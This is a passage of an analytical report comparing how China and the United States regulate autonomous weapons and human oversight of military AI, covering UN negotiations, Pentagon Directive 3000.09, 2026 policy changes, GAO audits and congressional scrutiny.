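China has voted just as cautiously. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee on completing the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported one that called for negotiations. China abstained both times, while the United States and Russia voted against both resolutions.

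The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, held every few years to decide on future work. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that in September the expert group had agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Since consensus means that nobody objected, China must at least have tolerated those elements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules.

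According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft at about two o'clock on the last night proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and many of the sessions were closed, so this is one side's account. Reuters also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

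The parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument. The experts may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that the parties were only postponing the problem.

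Løvold blames Russia and the United States, and Reuters adds Israel to the opponents of binding rules, but neither names China. The outcome suits China well because the talks stay in the forum it prefers, under a consensus rule, with the definition and the legal status still open. That isn't evidence that China worked for the result, and with Russia objecting so loudly, China had no need to object itself.

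The next two years will put more pressure on China's position, because the experts now have to write down what the instrument covers. If China keeps to all five features, the other parties can either accept a ban on a weapon nobody wants or leave the ban out. Some observers and former military officers quoted by Reuters say states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where one country could not block a text. A treaty from such a process could be much stricter, but it would bind the PLA only if China chose to join.

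## Is the American approach different?

Critics who say the PLA neglects human supervision usually imply that its rivals take more care. President Trump made the comparison official in June 2026, writing in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, without citing evidence, that unnamed competitors used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Three months later, American and Russian delegates in Geneva had a safeguard removed from the draft rules on autonomous weapons. It would have required a person to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report.

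### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. That version already contained the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, listed coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

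The directive requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. American officials explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even between functions of the same weapon. The judgment can be about when, where and why to use a weapon, so the commander in the invented coastal unit might have exercised enough judgment by writing the afternoon's rules.

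The requirements for testing and review are more demanding. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again. Certain weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, and two of the officials are the same both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

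| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In the coastal unit | Nearest published Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The afternoon's rules might be enough | China's 2022 Geneva paper, under which people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Trials with jamming and decoy boats | The 2022 testing regulations, which foreigners know only in outline |
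| New tests after a change in how the weapon operates | Tests of the mannequin update before the drones fly again | Sheng, Liang and Song's proposal for stability tests, which leaves wartime updates open |
| Senior approval before development and fielding | Four officials, in two rounds of three | No known equivalent |

In the first row, China's wording is arguably stricter. The comparable American requirement is an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and a drone that correctly follows a bad rule may not show any. But the Chinese condition comes from a diplomatic paper, while the American one is in a directive that Pentagon staff have to follow.

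Even full compliance might not have saved the sleeping fishermen, because the directive does not list the cases that testers must try.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Trump also ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but kept requirements for testing and for "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor and correct a system.

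By then the Pentagon had put more weight on speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for development. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report.

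In September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

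Some of this is sensible, because a second identical review adds little. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. If a unit guarding an empty strait has tested a weapon, a unit beside a fishing port could inherit the approval unless somebody recognises that the port is different. The memorandum covers only defences against drones and does not change the rules for using them in operations.

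Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its quoted mission is fielding cheap uncrewed weapons, adapting quickly and "winning the cost exchange", with no mention of human judgment. The published summary of Xi's July speech on combat capability doesn't mention human judgment either. Both omissions are weak evidence, since neither a mission statement nor a speech summary is a rule for opening fire.

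### Are the two sides building the same thing?

The American counterpart to the PLA's operational system is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis of American policy written after NSPM-11, criticises the plan for lacking a single clear definition. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which helps staffs find targets and combine intelligence, a formal programme and in effect the core of the plan. The services are still building their own versions, namely the Navy's Project Overmatch, the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control.

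Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, told senators that Ukraine's Delta software connects every drone, sensor and shooting platform in one network, whereas American systems are fragmented. In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon to get its contractors' products to exchange data. The PLA has a similar problem when its missile force and air force cannot agree on a target.

American planners also want people and machines to fight side by side, an approach they call human-machine or manned-unmanned teaming. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Army wants drones and robots to work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft by fiscal 2028, and plans to add robotics specialists to all applicable units.

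The two policies have similar aims, though PLA authors write more systematically about paralysing the enemy's whole system. They differ more in practice. American staffs use Maven in their daily work and have used AI in a large war, while the public evidence for the PLA's equivalents consists mostly of purchase requests and demonstrations. The Americans therefore have more experience of what goes wrong, which is useful if they record it and act on it.

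### Where does the person stand?

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

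This closely resembles the 2022 PLA Daily article that treated having a human in the loop as an intermediate stage. The American version may carry more authority because it appears in official doctrine rather than a newspaper article. But it comes from a chapter on the future, and the same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply.

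A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so they don't contradict each other. But the word "critical" allows for exceptions, just as "typically" did in the PLA Daily's description of human operators in missile defence.

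The directive also has a gap in its coverage of networks. CSIS argues that officials still apply its definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, although software at headquarters may choose the target and when to strike. Reviewers could therefore approve every drone in the coastal unit without examining a program that assigns the boats. China's 2022 paper has the same weakness because it is about a "device". CSIS wants the directive to cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change, tightening terms that people routinely confuse.

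Neither military's published policy guarantees a human decision for each attack, and both militaries expect human supervision to loosen. Their practices are harder to compare. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive, and the PLA reveals even less.

### Rules that outsiders can check

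The clearest contrast is in what each side publishes. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09, whereas foreigners know the PLA's testing regulations mainly from short announcements. The policies themselves may also differ, but outsiders cannot rule out that China has a strict directive it has not published.

American openness has limits. The Pentagon used to publish its targeting doctrine, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the newest public edition is from 2018.

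A published rule doesn't show that anyone follows it, either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at this in October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy while speeding its adoption. The programme rests on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, including oversight and monitoring. The principles and tenets are separate from Directive 3000.09, and the review's director told NPR that they are not formal instructions.

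GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, KJZZ reports. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Ten projects are under 3 per cent of that total, too few to show how common the gaps are.

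According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office responsible for the whole programme had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Testing also has wider problems. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports an earlier GAO finding that Pentagon policies do not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to weapons testing.

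American practice falls short of American policy, and outsiders can partly measure the gap. The PLA might do better or worse, but it has no equivalent of the GAO to publish the figures.

### Who asks the questions?

Congress, auditors and journalists can put questions to the Pentagon that no independent body can put to the PLA. The defense secretary must by law notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it. The Pentagon must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and tell Congress when it waives the senior review.

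A week after NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried update. He asked for answers within two weeks on how the Pentagon would prevent attacks on its own troops, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision has no legal force until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

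The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill out the office and define the council's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October. According to Vincent, the organisers of the new command have written that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress would still have some say because the Senate must confirm the four-star commander, as the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* points out.

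The United States and China differ in outside scrutiny of their militaries, both on paper and in practice. China has internal critics, including the experts in Bresnick's study who complained about missing test standards and the officials who warned of fabricated training results. These critics can expose faults, sometimes in print, but the Party decides what they may publish, and none of them can publicly demand an answer from the Central Military Commission.

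### Each side reads the other

Some of the similarity comes from imitation. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became the "third offset", an effort to use new technology to make up for Chinese and Russian gains in missiles and other weapons. His deputy, Robert Work, promoted human-machine collaboration, in which computers help people decide, and combat teaming between crewed and uncrewed systems. PLA writers followed these ideas closely and drew on them. PLA Daily published its commentary on American and Russian robotics plans in 2017, and Lu Zhisheng's article on human-machine coordination followed a year later. The idea reappeared in Washington in 2020, when CNAS proposed human-machine battle networks.

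The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 gave the PLA a more practical example. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reports on a PLA Daily commentary that called the war a "turning point". The newspaper said a military had for the first time used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing results. It concluded that the war had proved AI's practical value and that the PLA needed to transform quickly to gain an advantage. It wanted the PLA to focus on battlefield awareness, including software that tracks an enemy in real time and predicts its intentions.

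The war showed that a military can use AI at every stage. It is much weaker evidence that the software chose targets well, which depends on how many of its targets were wrong and how many of those mistakes people caught. Outsiders, including Chinese officers, can count strikes far more easily than errors. An army that learns from a rival's war this way will tend to copy the rival's speed before it copies the rival's checks on mistakes.

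### The same drift, or a real difference?

Much of the evidence suggests that both militaries are moving towards supervision by rules. Both want faster networks and face jamming and more targets than officers can examine. American doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason full autonomy may become necessary, and the PLA Daily cites an American war as a reason to hurry. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that a contributor to that newspaper described in 2020.

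The argument that the American approach is different depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose both countries had the coastal drones, and in each case the drones killed the sleeping fishermen after an untested update. In the American case, the update would have broken a published rule, unless that rule has since changed. A senator could ask who allowed it, auditors could ask for the test record, and a reporter could compare the answers. Officials who expect those questions have a reason to test updates first. Chinese investigators might find the same fault and punish somebody, but if they blamed the wrong officer or hid the finding, no outside body could reopen the case.

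That is a good argument for scrutiny, but it is about incentives. It can't show that American autonomous weapons are safer than Chinese ones today, because nobody has published comparable accident rates. The advantage also depends on the Pentagon keeping strict rules and enough people to apply them. If the updated directive dropped the requirement to retest changed software, Congress would be entitled to an explanation within 30 days, but the drones could fly without retesting in the meantime.
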